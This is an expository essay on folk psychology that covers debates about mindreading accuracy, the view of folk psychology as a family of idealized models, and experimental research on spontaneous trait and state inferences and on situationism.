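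When the situation is familiar or little depends on it, people care more about efficiency. They assume that those who seem similar to them think as they do, and they rely on stereotypes for those who seem different. Projecting one's own mind is quick, but it can lead people to assume that others share their knowledge.

People also interpret others in ways that protect their self-esteem or their view of the world. For example, sports fans credit their own team's wins to talent and hard work, but the other team's wins to luck and a biased referee. People often have several of these goals at once, and their goals can change in the middle of a conversation. The resulting interpretations range from rough sketches of someone's mind to detailed models, and from explanations to accusations.

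According to Spaulding, this explains how people can watch the same event and see different intentions. In 2014 Eric Garner died after a New York police officer put him in a chokehold, and a clear video recorded what happened. The radio program *This American Life* recorded two friends, a white police officer and a black producer who had worked in a correctional facility, watching the video together. The officer thought Garner was stalling and refusing arrest, even when he was on the ground. The producer thought Garner was trying to reason with the police, and then that he was in pain and telling the truth when he said he couldn't breathe. After four hours they had found almost no common ground. Spaulding acknowledges that such disagreements are partly about how police and citizens ought to behave. But the two women also disagreed about what Garner wanted and intended, and a theory that describes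 mindreading as one reliable procedure does not explain that.

Spaulding concludes that people often misread anyone outside their own circle of family and friends. Westra, in *When is mindreading accurate?*, thinks she is too pessimistic, because most of the beliefs we project onto others, such as that today is Tuesday, are ones that nearly everyone around us shares. He suggests that deliberating makes people's judgments more precise rather than more accurate. "It will rain in July" and "It will rain on the morning of July 3" may both turn out to be true, but only the second helps anyone plan a wedding. Similarly, a rough idea of what someone wants is enough when buying eggs from a cashier, but not in a serious conversation with one's partner.

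In her reply, Spaulding accepts the point about precision and agrees that nobody has good direct evidence of how often people misread one another. She proposes testing whether observers from different backgrounds agree about someone and then correctly predict what that person will do. Correct predictions alone would not show that the observers had read the person correctly, because where the situation largely determines what people do, an observer can be wrong about someone's thoughts and still right about the behavior. This also weakens Churchland's suggestion that the hypothesis that others have beliefs is credible because it predicts what they do, since some of those predictions would have succeeded whatever beliefs the observer had attributed.

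Some of the evidence that Spaulding cites fits poorly with her own view. Adults use more mental-state terms when they explain the behavior of people in their own group than when they explain the behavior of outsiders, and five- and six-year-olds are also more likely to attribute mental states to members of their own group without prompting. Spaulding infers that people tend to consider only outsiders' behavior and not its mental causes. This gives pluralists a strong example, because an observer who stereotypes a stranger without thinking about what the stranger wants is using the stereotype in place of mindreading.

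## The view that folk psychology is a family of idealized models

A person might predict a stranger's behavior from a stereotype and a friend's from her beliefs and desires, which are two very different ways of representing people. Scientists also often represent a single kind of object in very different ways. For example, physicists can model an atomic nucleus both as a drop of liquid and as particles arranged in shells, using each model for the questions it suits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* contrasts these two models.

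According to the model view, folk psychology is a set of idealized models that people apply to one another for various purposes, rather than a body of generalizations they believe. If so, Churchland's argument faces a problem, because it requires folk psychology to be a theory that can be false.

The idea comes from the philosophy of science. The psychologist Alison Gopnik had argued that children come to understand minds in the way that scientists develop theories. Ronald Giere replied to her in a short paper, *The Scientist as Adult* (1996). As Andrews and colleagues tell it, he had no quarrel with the idea that children use theories. He thought that Gopnik was wrong about what scientific theories are. They are models, he said, not sets of sentences, and children start building models of people through analogy and association. (He also raised what he called "the 1492 problem", which *Baby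 in the Labcoat* discusses. If children have always had the mental equipment for science, it is odd that science as we know it did not exist in 1492.)

### A structure and a construal

Physics textbooks represent a block on a ramp using a frictionless plane, an imaginary slope that doesn't resist sliding. If the slope has angle θ, the block accelerates at *g* sin θ, where *g* is 9.8 meters per second squared. At 30 degrees, that is 4.9 meters per second squared. A block of ice on a smooth metal ramp might accelerate at 4.5, but a crate with rubber feet won't move.

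The textbook formula is true of the imaginary frictionless plane because physicists define the plane that way. If a crate with rubber feet doesn't slide as the formula predicts, that shows only that the plane is a bad model of such crates.

Giere (2004), in *How Models Are Used to Represent Reality*, describes representation with the formula "S uses X to represent W for purposes P." A student (S) might use the frictionless plane (X) to represent a block of ice (W) in order to estimate when it will reach the bottom (P). Resemblance alone doesn't make one thing a model of another, since everything resembles everything else in some respect. The user has to pick the respects that matter. For example, when James Watson built a model of DNA from tin and cardboard, he was making a claim about DNA's shape, not its composition.

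Godfrey-Smith (2005), in *Folk Psychology as a Model*, uses the term "construal" for a user's view of how a model represents its target. Two scientists can construe the same model of the same target differently. One might treat it as a device for turning inputs into predictions, and the other as an accurate description of the target's internal workings. A model can be right or wrong about the world only under a construal.

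Giere treats laws in the same way. Simple laws always have exceptions, so philosophers often protect the laws with a clause such as "other things being equal". Churchland's law has a similar clause about conflicting desires and preferred strategies. Giere thinks that such clauses tend to make a law trivially true. He would keep the simple law, treat it as true of an imaginary agent, and ask which real people resemble that agent, when, and how closely.

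### Drivers, juries and dogs

Godfrey-Smith thinks ordinary people change how they construe the model all the time. A driver who wonders whether the man ahead wants to turn left only needs to know where that man's car will go. A jury that asks whether a man feared for his life when he fired the fatal shot cares about what was going on inside him. Both use the same model, but the jury construes it much more strongly.

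People can also often interpret each other without any definite construal. In April 2003 a US marine asked for conscientious objector status because he didn't want to kill people. He had joined a few months earlier, when a war in Iraq was already likely. We can ask what he was thinking when he joined, and suggest answers, without deciding how closely our story has to match events in his brain. If we then ask how sure he was that he would have to fight, we change the model itself, because we replace simple belief with degrees of belief. Godfrey-Smith calls such variants of the model "versions", to distinguish them from construals.

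Godfrey-Smith saw a change of construal at a philosophy conference that same year. The speakers had been discussing the demanding standards of rationality that a creature must meet to have beliefs. Then Frank Jackson began a question by saying that he found it obvious that some animals have beliefs. As Godfrey-Smith remembers it, many in the audience seemed to accept that one can of course attribute beliefs to a dog, and to have had a different kind of interpretation in mind until then. He doubts that they were switching between two meanings of "belief", because they would then need a third meaning for the beliefs of their three-year-olds. He thinks they were construing one model in two ways. People also apply the model to nations and political factions, and lately to chatbots that play a character.

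Daniel Stoljar suggested another explanation to Godfrey-Smith. Perhaps attributions of belief have fixed truth conditions, and people often use them loosely. Someone can usefully say the fridge is empty when there is a jar of mustard in it, although the sentence is strictly false. Godfrey-Smith grants that one could work this out in detail, and he doesn't think either side has the burden of proof. The choice between the explanations matters because, if Stoljar is right, everyday attributions could be useful and still all be false, as eliminativists say they are.

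### One act in three models

The philosopher Heidi Maibom came to the model view from the more traditional view that a theory consists of lawlike generalizations, which she still held in her doctoral thesis (Maibom 2000). There she also argued that people know the generalizations about minds in the ordinary way, since they agree with them when asked. But people find it hard to state nontrivial generalizations about the mind, so many theorists inferred that the knowledge must be tacit, like a speaker's knowledge of grammar. In 2003 Maibom argued that models make this inference unnecessary. For example, someone can work out whether a sofa will go around the bend in the stairs by picturing both, even if she can't state a single theorem of geometry.

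Godfrey-Smith agrees with her about this, but he thinks she tied models to a school in the philosophy of science that requires a strict structural match between a model and its target. He prefers a looser similarity because it lets people use one model for both the driver and the jury.

In 2007 Maibom distinguished three kinds of everyday model: models of goal-directed behavior, models of social norms, and models of beliefs and desires. (Her own example is a waiter, whom a customer can predict from his role.) Suppose that a man in a library hears his phone ring, grabs it and hurries toward the door. An observer could represent this in each of the three ways:

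- **As goal-directed behavior.** The model contains a man, an outcome and some obstacles. He is trying to get outside with the phone, so he will go around the book cart in his way.
- **As following a norm.** The model contains a library, its visitors and the standard that they don't take calls inside. He will not start talking until he is through the door, and neither would anyone else.
- **As the result of a belief and a desire.** He believes that the hospital is calling about his mother, and he wants to hear the news. If the phone stops ringing he will call back at once, and he will hurry even if the caller is really selling insurance.

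All three fit what the man has done so far, but their predictions differ if the librarian calls out that he may answer at his desk. The norm then gives him no reason to leave, and if he wants the news, he will stop and answer. An observer who has attributed to him only the goal of getting outside will expect him to keep walking.

A model's fit doesn't show that any observer used it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Folk Psychology as a Theory*, the philosopher Marc Slors warns against what he calls the model-model fallacy. Theorists can use a model of mindreading to describe how two people get past each other in a corridor, and then assume that the two were reading each other's minds.

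In the blog post *Model Theory*, Spaulding instead describes one core model with innate elements. It distinguishes beliefs from desires, and it takes a person's perceptions as input and gives their behavior as output. With experience, people elaborate the core into models of particular groups and individuals by adding norms, roles, stereotypes and personal histories. For Spaulding, the rule about phones is a detail that an observer adds to a model of the man's mind, whereas for Maibom it belongs to a model that works without modeling his mind.

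The view also allows for simulation. An observer may know what someone believes and wants but not how these will interact. Godfrey-Smith suggests that the observer can then run those beliefs and desires through her own reasoning, much as an engineer tests a scaled-down wing in a wind tunnel.

The case for this view rests mostly on how well the comparison with science fits everyday practice. Godfrey-Smith saw one possible test, which is whether children learn to use the model before they have any construal of it. Gopnik told him the evidence didn't support this.

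### Whether misfit can refute a model

Godfrey-Smith says that folk psychology itself is committed to "nothing." Dennett once held that it makes no claims about the causes inside our heads, while Fodor held that it makes strong ones, and Ramsey and colleagues held that it makes even stronger ones. Godfrey-Smith thinks they were defending different construals of the same model, none of which is compulsory. In the abstract of *Folk Psychology as a Model*, he promises to "dissolve" the debate over eliminativism.

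If a model fits some cases badly, the natural response is to stop using it for those cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Peter Carruthers argued in 2025 that the belief-desire model fails for habits, fast skilled performances and many acts that emotions drive. Churchland could add these to his list of the theory's failures. A defender of the model view would treat them as cases outside the model's range and keep using it where it works, such as to predict that someone who expects rain and wants to stay dry will take an umbrella.

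This response can turn into an excuse if every failed prediction is dismissed as a case where the model doesn't apply. The model would then be no better than a law that allows any exception. Giere's own practice suggests guarding against this by specifying a class of systems beforehand, then testing randomly chosen members of it. Excluding habits, for example, is fair if we can tell which acts are habits before we see whether the predictions fail.

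Eliminativists have a better reply, which is that a model can be useful even if the things it posits do not exist. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot modeled the steam engine as a kind of water mill, driven by a fluid called caloric that flows from hot to cold. From this model he derived the correct and important result that the efficiency of an ideal engine depends only on the two temperatures it works between. But caloric does not exist, and restricting the model to steam engines would not have changed that.

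The frictionless plane is a misleading comparison here because it only omits friction, whereas Carnot's model added caloric, a fluid that doesn't exist. We can see the block and the ramp without the model, so its errors could not make us doubt that they exist. Churchland denies that we have such independent access to beliefs, since he thinks that introspection applies the same theory. A physicist also knows how to correct for the missing friction. She can subtract μ*g* cos θ, where μ measures how rough the surfaces are, and get the right acceleration, but nobody knows what to subtract in the case of belief.

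Michael Kirchhoff makes a related complaint about mental fictionalists, who hold that minds full of contentful inner states are a useful pretense. They compare these states to ideal gases and point masses, but Kirchhoff answers that the mental fictions, unlike the physical ones, don't help us explain or predict anything. This seems too strong as a claim about everyday prediction, since knowing a dinner guest's beliefs helps us a lot in predicting where he will pour his coffee next. But this usefulness doesn't show that the states exist, because the theory of caloric was also useful, and the heat fluid it described doesn't exist.

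We therefore can't infer from the model's success that beliefs exist, but we can't conclude that they don't either, since models are sometimes right about what they posit. Giere points out that nobody could directly observe the double helix when Watson and Crick settled on it, and he sees no good reason to doubt that DNA has that structure. Whether beliefs are real, like the double helix, or nonexistent, like caloric, depends on what brains contain, as it did on Churchland's view.

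The debate therefore remains. A jury's answer about what was going on inside the man who fired can be false. If brains contained nothing like fear or belief, every such answer would be false, even if drivers still coordinated well at junctions. Under the model view, though, each side must state its claim more exactly.

A realist has to say which parts of the model correspond to something in the brain, and how closely, while an eliminativist has to say which construal the evidence refutes. The networks that Ramsey and colleagues trained threaten the view that the brain stores each belief separately, but not the "minimalist" construal that Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, defends as compatible with even the most radical developments in cognitive science.

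An instrumentalist, who uses the model only to predict, avoids both tasks but still has to explain why the predictions come true. Giere's example of water suggests how. Engineers treat water in pipes as a continuous fluid, while physicists who study the jittering of tiny particles suspended in water treat it as molecules. The molecular model can explain the jittering, which the fluid model can't, and it can in principle also explain why the fluid model works. If neuroscience explained the success of belief-desire predictions in the same way, beliefs might turn out to be real but unlike what the strong construals say, just as water turned out to be real but not continuous.

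### Eliminating the family or its members

If Maibom is right that there are separate kinds of model, evidence against one need not count against the others. An observer could stop attributing beliefs altogether and still expect library visitors to take their calls outside. On Spaulding's account, evidence against beliefs would also count against every elaborated model of a group or a person, because each has the distinction between beliefs and desires at its core.

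Scientists can also keep part of a model and drop the rest. Godfrey-Smith's example is Kim Sterelny's work on why some animals evolved desires when simpler drives would seem to be enough. The only part of the everyday concept of desire left in that work is the contrast between states that register how things are and states that represent what the animal wants. A future science of the brain might keep that contrast and drop the idea that beliefs have contents that a that-clause can state. Godfrey-Smith thinks the question of whether this would vindicate or undermine folk psychology is badly posed. Whether scientists kept using the word "belief" would depend partly on whether they wanted to stress change or continuity. But a state without such a content is not a propositional attitude, so Churchland would be right even if scientists kept the word.

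## Whether people infer traits without inferring mental states

When a woman hands a stranger her umbrella in the rain, an observer might conclude that she is generous without considering what she wants. Andrews and Westra disagree about whether people ordinarily do this, and experiments ought to help settle the question.

Psychologists studied how people infer traits from behavior well before this debate, and their results bear on three claims of different strength. The first is that people infer traits from behavior without being asked or intending to, which is called spontaneous trait inference. The second is that people infer traits before anything else. The third is that people infer traits without inferring any mental states. Only the third would count against Westra, but researchers designed most of the experiments to test the first.

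### Detecting an inference that nobody asked for

If an experimenter asks people what they think of someone, the question may prompt them to infer a trait. Researchers therefore give participants another task, usually memorizing sentences, and look for traces of a trait word that the sentences did not contain. They have four main ways of doing this.

In a 1984 cued-recall study, Laraine Winter and James Uleman asked people to memorize sentences, including one about a secretary who solves the mystery halfway through a book. They later tested recall, giving some participants a trait word such as "clever" as a hint, and these hints worked well. Bassili and Smith (1986), in *On the Spontaneity of Trait Attribution*, point out that the case for trait inference during reading relies on encoding specificity, the principle that a hint helps people remember something if they stored the two together.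 If "clever" brings back the secretary, the participant probably thought of it while reading. But a participant who hadn't could also see the hint, wonder what clever people do, and arrive at solving mysteries. The result also doesn't show whether participants thought the secretary was clever or only that solving the mystery was clever.

The savings-in-relearning method tests whether people link a trait to a face. Participants see photographs of people with statements about what those people did. Later they memorize photographs paired with trait words. If they learn "cruel" more easily with the face of a man who said he kicked a puppy, they had probably already linked the two. The experimenter measures how much learning this link saves them.

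The link may be only an association, however. Donal Carlston and colleagues found in 1995 that listeners also attribute to speakers the traits they describe in others, so a man who tells us that his neighbor kicked a puppy comes to seem a little cruel. Kruse (2022) reports in *Spontaneous State Inferences* that this transfer is typically about half as strong as the effect for people who describe their own behavior. In another experiment, known as the case of the superstitious banana, participants formed similar links between traits and objects.

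In a false recognition experiment, participants read sentences such as "Marvin laughed about the joke", each naming a person and shown with that person's photograph. Later they see Marvin's face with the word "jolly" and say whether the word was in his sentence. The experimenter compares how often they wrongly say yes with how often they do so for traits implied by someone else's sentence. In *The person reference process in spontaneous trait inferences*, Todorov and Uleman showed two faces with every sentence. Participants made more errors when a trait appeared with the face of the person the sentence described than with the other face, even with 120 faces and even after a week.

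This is better evidence that people attach the trait to the person but weaker evidence about when they do so, because a participant who remembers that Marvin laughed might connect him with "jolly" only on seeing the word. Participants in one such experiment could recall only 12% of the behaviors, so remembering the behavior can't explain most of the errors, but Kruse thinks it probably explains some.

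Probe recognition is better at showing when the inference happens. Participants read a sentence and immediately have to say whether a certain word was in it. If the sentence implied "jolly" without containing it, they take longer to say no, or they wrongly say yes. *On-Line Evidence for Spontaneous Trait Inferences at Encoding* (Uleman, Hon and colleagues, 1996) reports three experiments of this kind as evidence that people infer traits while they read. But a slow answer doesn't show that the participant has drawn a conclusion about the person in the sentence, since the word "joke" may bring "jolly" to mind no matter who is laughing. Researchers can check for this by using roughly the same words in a sentence that doesn't imply the trait, such as "Marvin read a joke about someone laughing". Diana Orghian and colleagues made this comparison and found no effect of the words alone, at least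 for their set of sentences.

### How strong the evidence for spontaneous traits is

In *Spontaneous Trait Inferences From Behavior*, Bott, Brockmann and colleagues (2022) combined the results of 86 publications with 13,630 participants and found an average effect of dz = 0.59. This measure is the average difference between the critical and control conditions, divided by the standard deviation of that difference across participants. If the differences are normally distributed, an effect of this size means that about 72% of participants show a difference in the expected direction.

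Effects varied a great deal between studies. They were larger with methods that rely on long-term memory, such as false recognition, than with methods that test people right after reading, such as probe recognition. Kruse, who worked on the meta-analysis, gives the averages as 0.68 and 0.38. The gap is what we would expect if participants in the long-term memory studies make some of the inferences only when they see the trait word. But the smaller average is still well above zero, and Bott and colleagues found that the effect survived checks for publication bias and many changes of method. (Whether participants came from an individualist or a more collectivist culture made no clear difference.)

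People therefore do infer traits spontaneously from the sentences in these studies, but the sentences are unusual. Kruse lists a farmer who paints a swastika on a synagogue, a speaker who "usually" crawls out of bed at noon, and one who hates animals and kicks a puppy out of the way. The first act is so extreme that hardly anything but the farmer's character could explain it. Readers can tell from the word "usually" that the second behavior is a lasting tendency, which is most of what a trait is. The speaker who hates animals states an attitude, so a reader who concludes that he is cruel already knows something about his mind. That conclusion can't be an example of inferring a trait without a mental state.

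### Whether traits come first

All four methods are also limited to finding trait inferences, because the experimenters test participants with trait words. In *Is There a Hierarchy of Social Inferences?* (2012), Malle and Holbrook tested for four kinds of inference at once.

The researchers taught students a set of one-word questions. "INTENTIONAL?" asked whether the person in a sentence had acted on purpose. The others asked whether the student had detected a goal, a personality trait, or what the person was thinking, which included anything the person saw, heard or knew. Students read a sentence for five seconds, saw one of the questions, and pressed a key for yes or no as quickly as possible. Those who said they had detected a goal, thought or trait then had to say what it was.

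Twelve of the 36 behaviors came from Winter and Uleman's trait-implying sentences, twelve were meant to suggest a goal, and Malle and Holbrook picked the other twelve to represent everyday behavior. They turned the sentences into short videos for the third and fourth studies, and in the fourth they also changed some of the question words. The table shows how often students said yes and how long those answers took, in milliseconds.

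| Study | Acted on purpose | Goal or desire | Belief | Personality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentences (36 students) | 84%, 1,573 | 82%, 1,640 | 69%, 1,702 | 46%, 1,797 |
| Sentences again (47) | 91%, 1,535 | 91%, 1,590 | 69%, 1,754 | 55%, 1,820 |
| Videos (40) | 85%, 1,332 | 89%, 1,304 | 72%, 1,418 | 42%, 1,525 |
| Videos, new question words (44) | 80%, 1,436 | 75%, 1,471 | 54%, 1,695 | 51%, 1,721 |

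In a fifth study, 67 students watched the videos and stopped each one as soon as they noticed what they were looking for. They took 3.5 seconds on average to see that an act was intentional, 3.6 to see a goal, 3.9 to see a belief and 4.6 to see a trait.

People reported traits more often for the sentences that psychologists had used to demonstrate trait inference than for everyday behaviors. In the first study, students reported a trait for 70% of the behaviors in those sentences and 36% of the everyday ones. But even with those sentences, they reported traits no more often than goals, and not reliably faster. In these studies, the second claim, that people infer traits first, is therefore false for everyday behavior and unsupported even for sentences chosen to favor it.

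The students knew that a question was coming, so their inferences were not spontaneous as those in Winter and Uleman's study were. Malle and Holbrook reply that the students had mostly made the inferences before the question appeared. Students took about as long to answer whether the person had a goal as to answer whether the person was male, which they could tell directly from the sentence.

The slower answers about personality are harder to interpret. A single act is weak evidence of a lasting trait, so a careful student may hesitate before saying yes, and finding the right trait word also takes time. Malle and Holbrook also suggest that participants in the older experiments may have stored what the person wanted and considered the trait only when they saw the word for it. That would fit the larger effects in long-term memory studies, but it fits probe recognition less well, because considering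 the trait only slows the answer in that task.

This order is not a problem for Westra's account. He says that observers start from a person's character when they already know something about it, but Malle and Holbrook's student participants saw only strangers, and saw each one only once.

The table also offers pluralists some support. Students reported beliefs less often than goals in every study, so they must sometimes have found a goal without finding a belief. In those cases they could not have used Churchland's law, which predicts action from a desire and a belief together. Even the figure for goals may overstate how much the students thought about minds, because someone can answer "a clean car" to the question about a goal by thinking only about the car. When Malle and Holbrook asked whether students had detected what the person *wanted*, 75% said yes, compared with 89% when they asked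 about a goal.

### Amused, tired or interested

Kruse returned to the older, indirect methods to look for states as well as traits. First he asked 55 people to rate 323 adjectives by how stable a characteristic each describes. He used the most stable ones, such as "introverted", as trait words, and the most changeable, such as "thirsty", as state words. He then wrote sentences about fairly ordinary behavior and left out hints such as "usually".

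In his first experiment, some participants read sentences that implied traits and others read sentences that implied states. The trait group wrongly remembered 30% of the traits implied by a person's sentence, compared with 21% of those implied by another person's sentence. In the state group, the figures were 45% and 33%. In a laboratory repeat, the figures were 29% and 20% for traits, and 51% and 31% for states.

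Each of these sentences implied either a trait or a state, so Kruse may simply have written some from which nobody would infer a trait. For the next two experiments he used sentences that imply both. "Vanessa read the book until late at night" suggests that she is studious and also that she was interested. In a false recognition test with 365 participants, both effects appeared again. In a probe recognition test with 341 participants, people took 35 milliseconds longer to reject an implied trait than a trait from someone else's sentence, and the corresponding delay for states was 52 milliseconds. A strong trait effect did not tend to go with a weak state effect, either across sentences or across participants. Participants therefore do not seem to have been choosing between inferring a trait and inferring a state.

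People treat state words and trait words differently when they predict behavior, even though some state words, such as "sad", can also describe a trait. Kruse asked 97 people how likely it was that someone would repeat a behavior. Their average answer was 73 out of 100 when he had described the person with the trait word, as in "Marvin is jolly", and 69 when he had used the state word, as in "Marvin is amused". The difference is small but reliable.

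Two further experiments tested whether participants were drawing conclusions about the person or merely associating a word with a face. In one, Kruse printed some sentences in red and told participants that these had nothing to do with the person in the photograph. If people infer states from behavior, the red sentences should have no effect on state judgments, and they had almost none (0.01, compared with 0.34 for the relevant sentences, in the same units as before). For traits, the irrelevant sentences had almost as large an effect as the relevant ones (0.27 compared with 0.32). In the other experiment, participants saw two people at once, each of whom described the other. The trait results were similar, but the state effect was too small to be reliable even for the person being described. Kruse suspects that the task was too complicated.

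The trait results from these two experiments pose a problem for both sides. If much of what psychologists have called trait inference is an association between a face and a word, then people do link others with traits without thinking about their minds, as pluralists say. But an association that forms just as well when the behavior is someone else's is a poor basis for prediction, because a person who expected cruelty from everyone who reported a cruel act would often be wrong.

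Kruse's results are further evidence against the idea that traits come first. They are weaker evidence about beliefs and desires, because the states he studied are mostly moods, degrees of attention and bodily conditions, such as being amused, bored or tired. Being tired isn't a propositional attitude, since nobody is tired *that* something is the case. Andrews holds that people attribute behavior to moods and emotions, among other things, so she could accept everything Kruse found.

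### Using traits to infer states, and states to infer traits

People might infer both traits and mental states without using either to infer the other. *Evidence for bidirectional causation between trait and mental state inferences* (Lin and Thornton, 2023) reports four preregistered studies, with 762 participants, that tested whether people use one to infer the other.

In their first two studies, Lin and Thornton tested whether people who seem alike in their traits also seem alike in their mental states. In one, participants rated the traits of people in 51 film clips and home videos, and Lin and Thornton compared these ratings with what viewers in an earlier study had thought the same people were feeling. In the other, participants rated ten people they knew on twelve traits and on how often each person experienced twelve states, such as awe, dread or planning. Lin and Thornton compared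 every pair of people in each study and found that similarity in traits correlated with similarity in states, weakly for the strangers in the videos (*r* = 0.13) and more strongly for friends and family (*r* = 0.40).

The other two studies were experiments. In one, participants learned about the mental states of a person named James or Mary. They read, for example, that James was at the gym, guessed whether he felt fatigue or enjoyment, and found out whether they were right. After going through 25 situations three times each, they rated the person's traits. The more two versions of the person differed in their mental states, the more their trait ratings differed (*r* = 0.13). In the last study, participants read a description of a person's traits, such as warm but incompetent, and chose which of six mental states the person would be in across thirty situations. The more two people's traits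 differed, the more the states chosen for them differed (*r* = 0.12). Warmth mainly affected how pleasant the states were, and competence mainly affected how rational they were.

These experiments show that people can reason from traits to mental states and back again, which supports the part of Westra's account that the order of inference leaves open. Lin and Thornton conclude that the two kinds of inference continually run in parallel. That goes beyond their evidence, because they asked participants for every rating. People who think about James's traits can use them to guess what he feels at the gym, but they might not do so unless asked.

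Research on ulterior motives also suggests that people consider motives when they judge traits. People rate someone who helps in the hope of a reward as less helpful than someone who helps because a job requires it. Observers seem to care about what the helper wanted, and not just about outside pressure, because both helpers respond to their situation. Glenn Reeder and others have built models in which people infer traits partly from motives, and Malle and Holbrook's finding that people infer goals before traits fits those models. But the stories in experiments on ulterior motives usually make the motive obvious. The experiments therefore show that people use a motive when they know it, as in the example of Ruth and her boss, but not that they look for one whenever they call somebody helpful.

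In 1967 Edward Jones and Victor Harris showed people an essay for or against Fidel Castro and told some of them that the writer had not been free to choose a side. Those readers still tended to think that the writer agreed with the essay. Psychologists often cite this as evidence that people neglect the situation and are quick to explain behavior by a person's lasting character. However, the readers inferred the writer's opinion of Castro, which is a propositional attitude.

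### Brains, infants and autism

Evidence from brain imaging suggests that how people think about others' characters is closely related to how they think about mental states. Lin and Thornton describe a 2019 study in which one group of participants thought about famous people and another thought about various mental states. The researchers could reconstruct the pattern of brain activity for a famous person by adding up the patterns for the mental states, weighted by how often people thought the person was in each one. This would make sense if our idea of a cheerful person is largely an idea of someone who is often happy. But the study doesn't show that people think about mental states again whenever they hear the word "cheerful". They may have used mental states to form their idea of a cheerful person and no longer need to think about those states to use it.

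Malle and Holbrook note that children distinguish intentional from unintentional acts between six and eighteen months and understand desires in their second year, long before they understand personality. This order fits Andrews's view that traits are separate from mental states, but it also fits the view that children need to understand mental states in order to understand traits. Children who do well on tests about mental states tend to do well later on tests about personality, but success with personality doesn't predict success with mental states, which favors the second view.

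Research on younger infants does not clearly show that they infer traits without inferring mental states. In a 2007 experiment by Kiley Hamlin and colleagues, infants watched one figure help another up a hill and a third push it back down, and most then reached for the helper. If they saw the helper as nice, they attributed something like a trait long before they understood belief. But to recognize that one figure was helping, they also had to recognize what the other was trying to do, which means they had already attributed a goal. The preference itself is also in doubt, because a large replication by laboratories in many countries did not find it.

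Andrews's own example of using traits without understanding minds was Social Stories, a method for teaching autistic children. Carol Gray, who devised the method, recommends including sentences about what other people think and feel, so a child who learns from the stories isn't learning about behavior alone. Malle (2005), in *Folk Theory of Mind*, adds that most autistic children have trouble attributing beliefs but less trouble attributing desires. If that is right, a child who fails a false-belief test such as the Maxi task may still be thinking about what other people want.

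Westra's more general criticism is that what some people can do may not be what most people do. Malle quotes reports from an e-mail discussion among autistic people that give this some support. One participant said that she knew people's faces "down to the acne scars" but wasn't sure what information about them she was trying to process. Another could analyze people well if given time, but sometimes understood part of a conversation only hours or days afterward. If understanding others without quick mindreading is like this, most people don't do it in social situations such as dinner parties. But these are a few people's descriptions of their own experience, and they concern social life in general rather than traits.

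### How often a trait could come without a mental state

None of these studies measured how often people infer a trait without inferring a mental state, but Malle and Holbrook's figures set an upper limit. In their first study, students reported a goal for 82% of the behaviors and a trait for 46%. They could therefore have inferred a trait without a goal for at most 18% of the behaviors, which is 39% of all the traits they inferred. Malle and Holbrook asked each student only one question about each behavior, so the share of traits inferred without a goal could be anywhere from 0% to 39%.

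The most encouraging result for a pluralist is that students found a goal in 72% of the trait-implying sentences, compared with 86% of the everyday behaviors, and took longer to find it. Perhaps a behavior that is obviously generous or rude gives people less reason to ask what the person wanted. Malle and Holbrook instead attribute the difference to a few sentences that describe odd behavior. For example, students took 1.1 seconds to say that a plumber who slips an extra $50 into his wife's purse did so on purpose, but 1.8 seconds to say that they had detected his goal.

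To support the third claim, an experimenter would have to show that people still infer traits when something stops them from inferring mental states. Kruse came closest to such a test by having participants keep other information in mind while they read. If traits were easier to infer than states, this load should have weakened the state effect more. With simple sentences, it weakened both effects by about the same amount, and with sentences that implied a trait and a state together, a heavy load removed both. But beliefs may well take more effort to infer than states such as being tired or amused, and none of these experiments tested whether a busy reader who stops thinking about what Vanessa believed would still think of her as studious.

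## How accurate trait predictions are, and what situations explain

Someone who decides that Vanessa is studious because she read late one night can use that trait to predict her behavior only if she also reads on other nights. The psychologist Walter Mischel's 1968 review of the research, *Personality and Assessment*, cast doubt on such predictions. The correlation between a trait measured by questionnaire and what people did in a particular situation was usually only about 0.2 to 0.3. Even at 0.3, differences in the trait account for just 9% of the variation in behavior.

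Experiments on helping suggested that small features of the situation can matter more than a person's traits. Doris and Stich (2012) list several in *As a Matter of Fact*. In one, 63% of passers-by with time to spare helped a man in distress, compared with 10% of those in a hurry. In another, 80% helped an apparently injured man who had dropped some books, but only 15% did so when a power lawnmower was running nearby.

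The philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris used such results to argue for situationism, the view that most people do not have broad character traits. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016), a person with a broad trait shows it reliably across very different situations. A temperate person, for example, eats and drinks moderately at home, in restaurants and at airports. Harman and Doris accept that people have narrow traits, such as eating moderately at home. But they argue that if most people were compassionate, a lawnmower would not have so much influence on whether people help an injured man. In *Lack of Character* (2002), Doris concludes that, put "crudely", people typically lack character, though he allows that a few may have it.

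Some of the evidence has held up badly. In a famous 1972 experiment, 88% of people who had just found a dime in a phone booth helped a stranger pick up dropped papers, compared with 4% of those who hadn't, but the Stanford Encyclopedia notes problems in replicating it. Bystanders in real emergencies also seem more helpful than those in laboratories. In 219 security-camera recordings of public aggression in three countries, at least one bystander intervened 91% of the time. (On average about 16 people were present and fewer than four of them intervened, so most bystanders still did nothing.)

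Westra points out in *Getting to know you* that the argument also has a gap, because the experiments compare groups and observe each person only once. Being in a hurry makes people less helpful on average, but the 10% who stopped anyway may be the kind of people who would help in most situations. To find out, researchers have to observe the same people many times.

### One act and twenty acts

Suppose half the people in an office are helpful and help 65% of the time when a colleague needs something, while the other half help 35% of the time. The correlation between being helpful and helping on any one occasion is then 0.3, the top of Mischel's range.

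Clara is one of the helpful people and Dan is not. On a single occasion, the chance that Clara helps and Dan doesn't is 0.65 × 0.65, or about 42%, and the chance of the reverse is 0.35 × 0.35, or about 12%. The rest of the time they do the same thing. Over twenty occasions, Clara helps 13 times on average and Dan 7 times, and the chance that she helps more often than he does is 96%. The correlation between being helpful and the number of times someone helps rises to about 0.81.

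In general, if a trait correlates at *r* with a single act, and the other influences on each act are independent, the trait correlates with the average of *n* acts at

*r*√*n* / √(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*²).

The trait influences each act no more than before. But the other influences, such as Clara's mood or a deadline, tend to cancel out over many occasions, while the trait's influence remains.

In *Challenging Doris' Attack on Aggregation*, Fleeson (2017) uses averaging to argue that behavior related to virtues is highly predictable and that people differ in broad virtues. He also discusses the concern that the result depends on which acts are averaged. Twenty favors in one office would show only that Clara has a narrow trait. To show that she is helpful in general, we would need to see her help strangers and family, and help when she is in a hurry.

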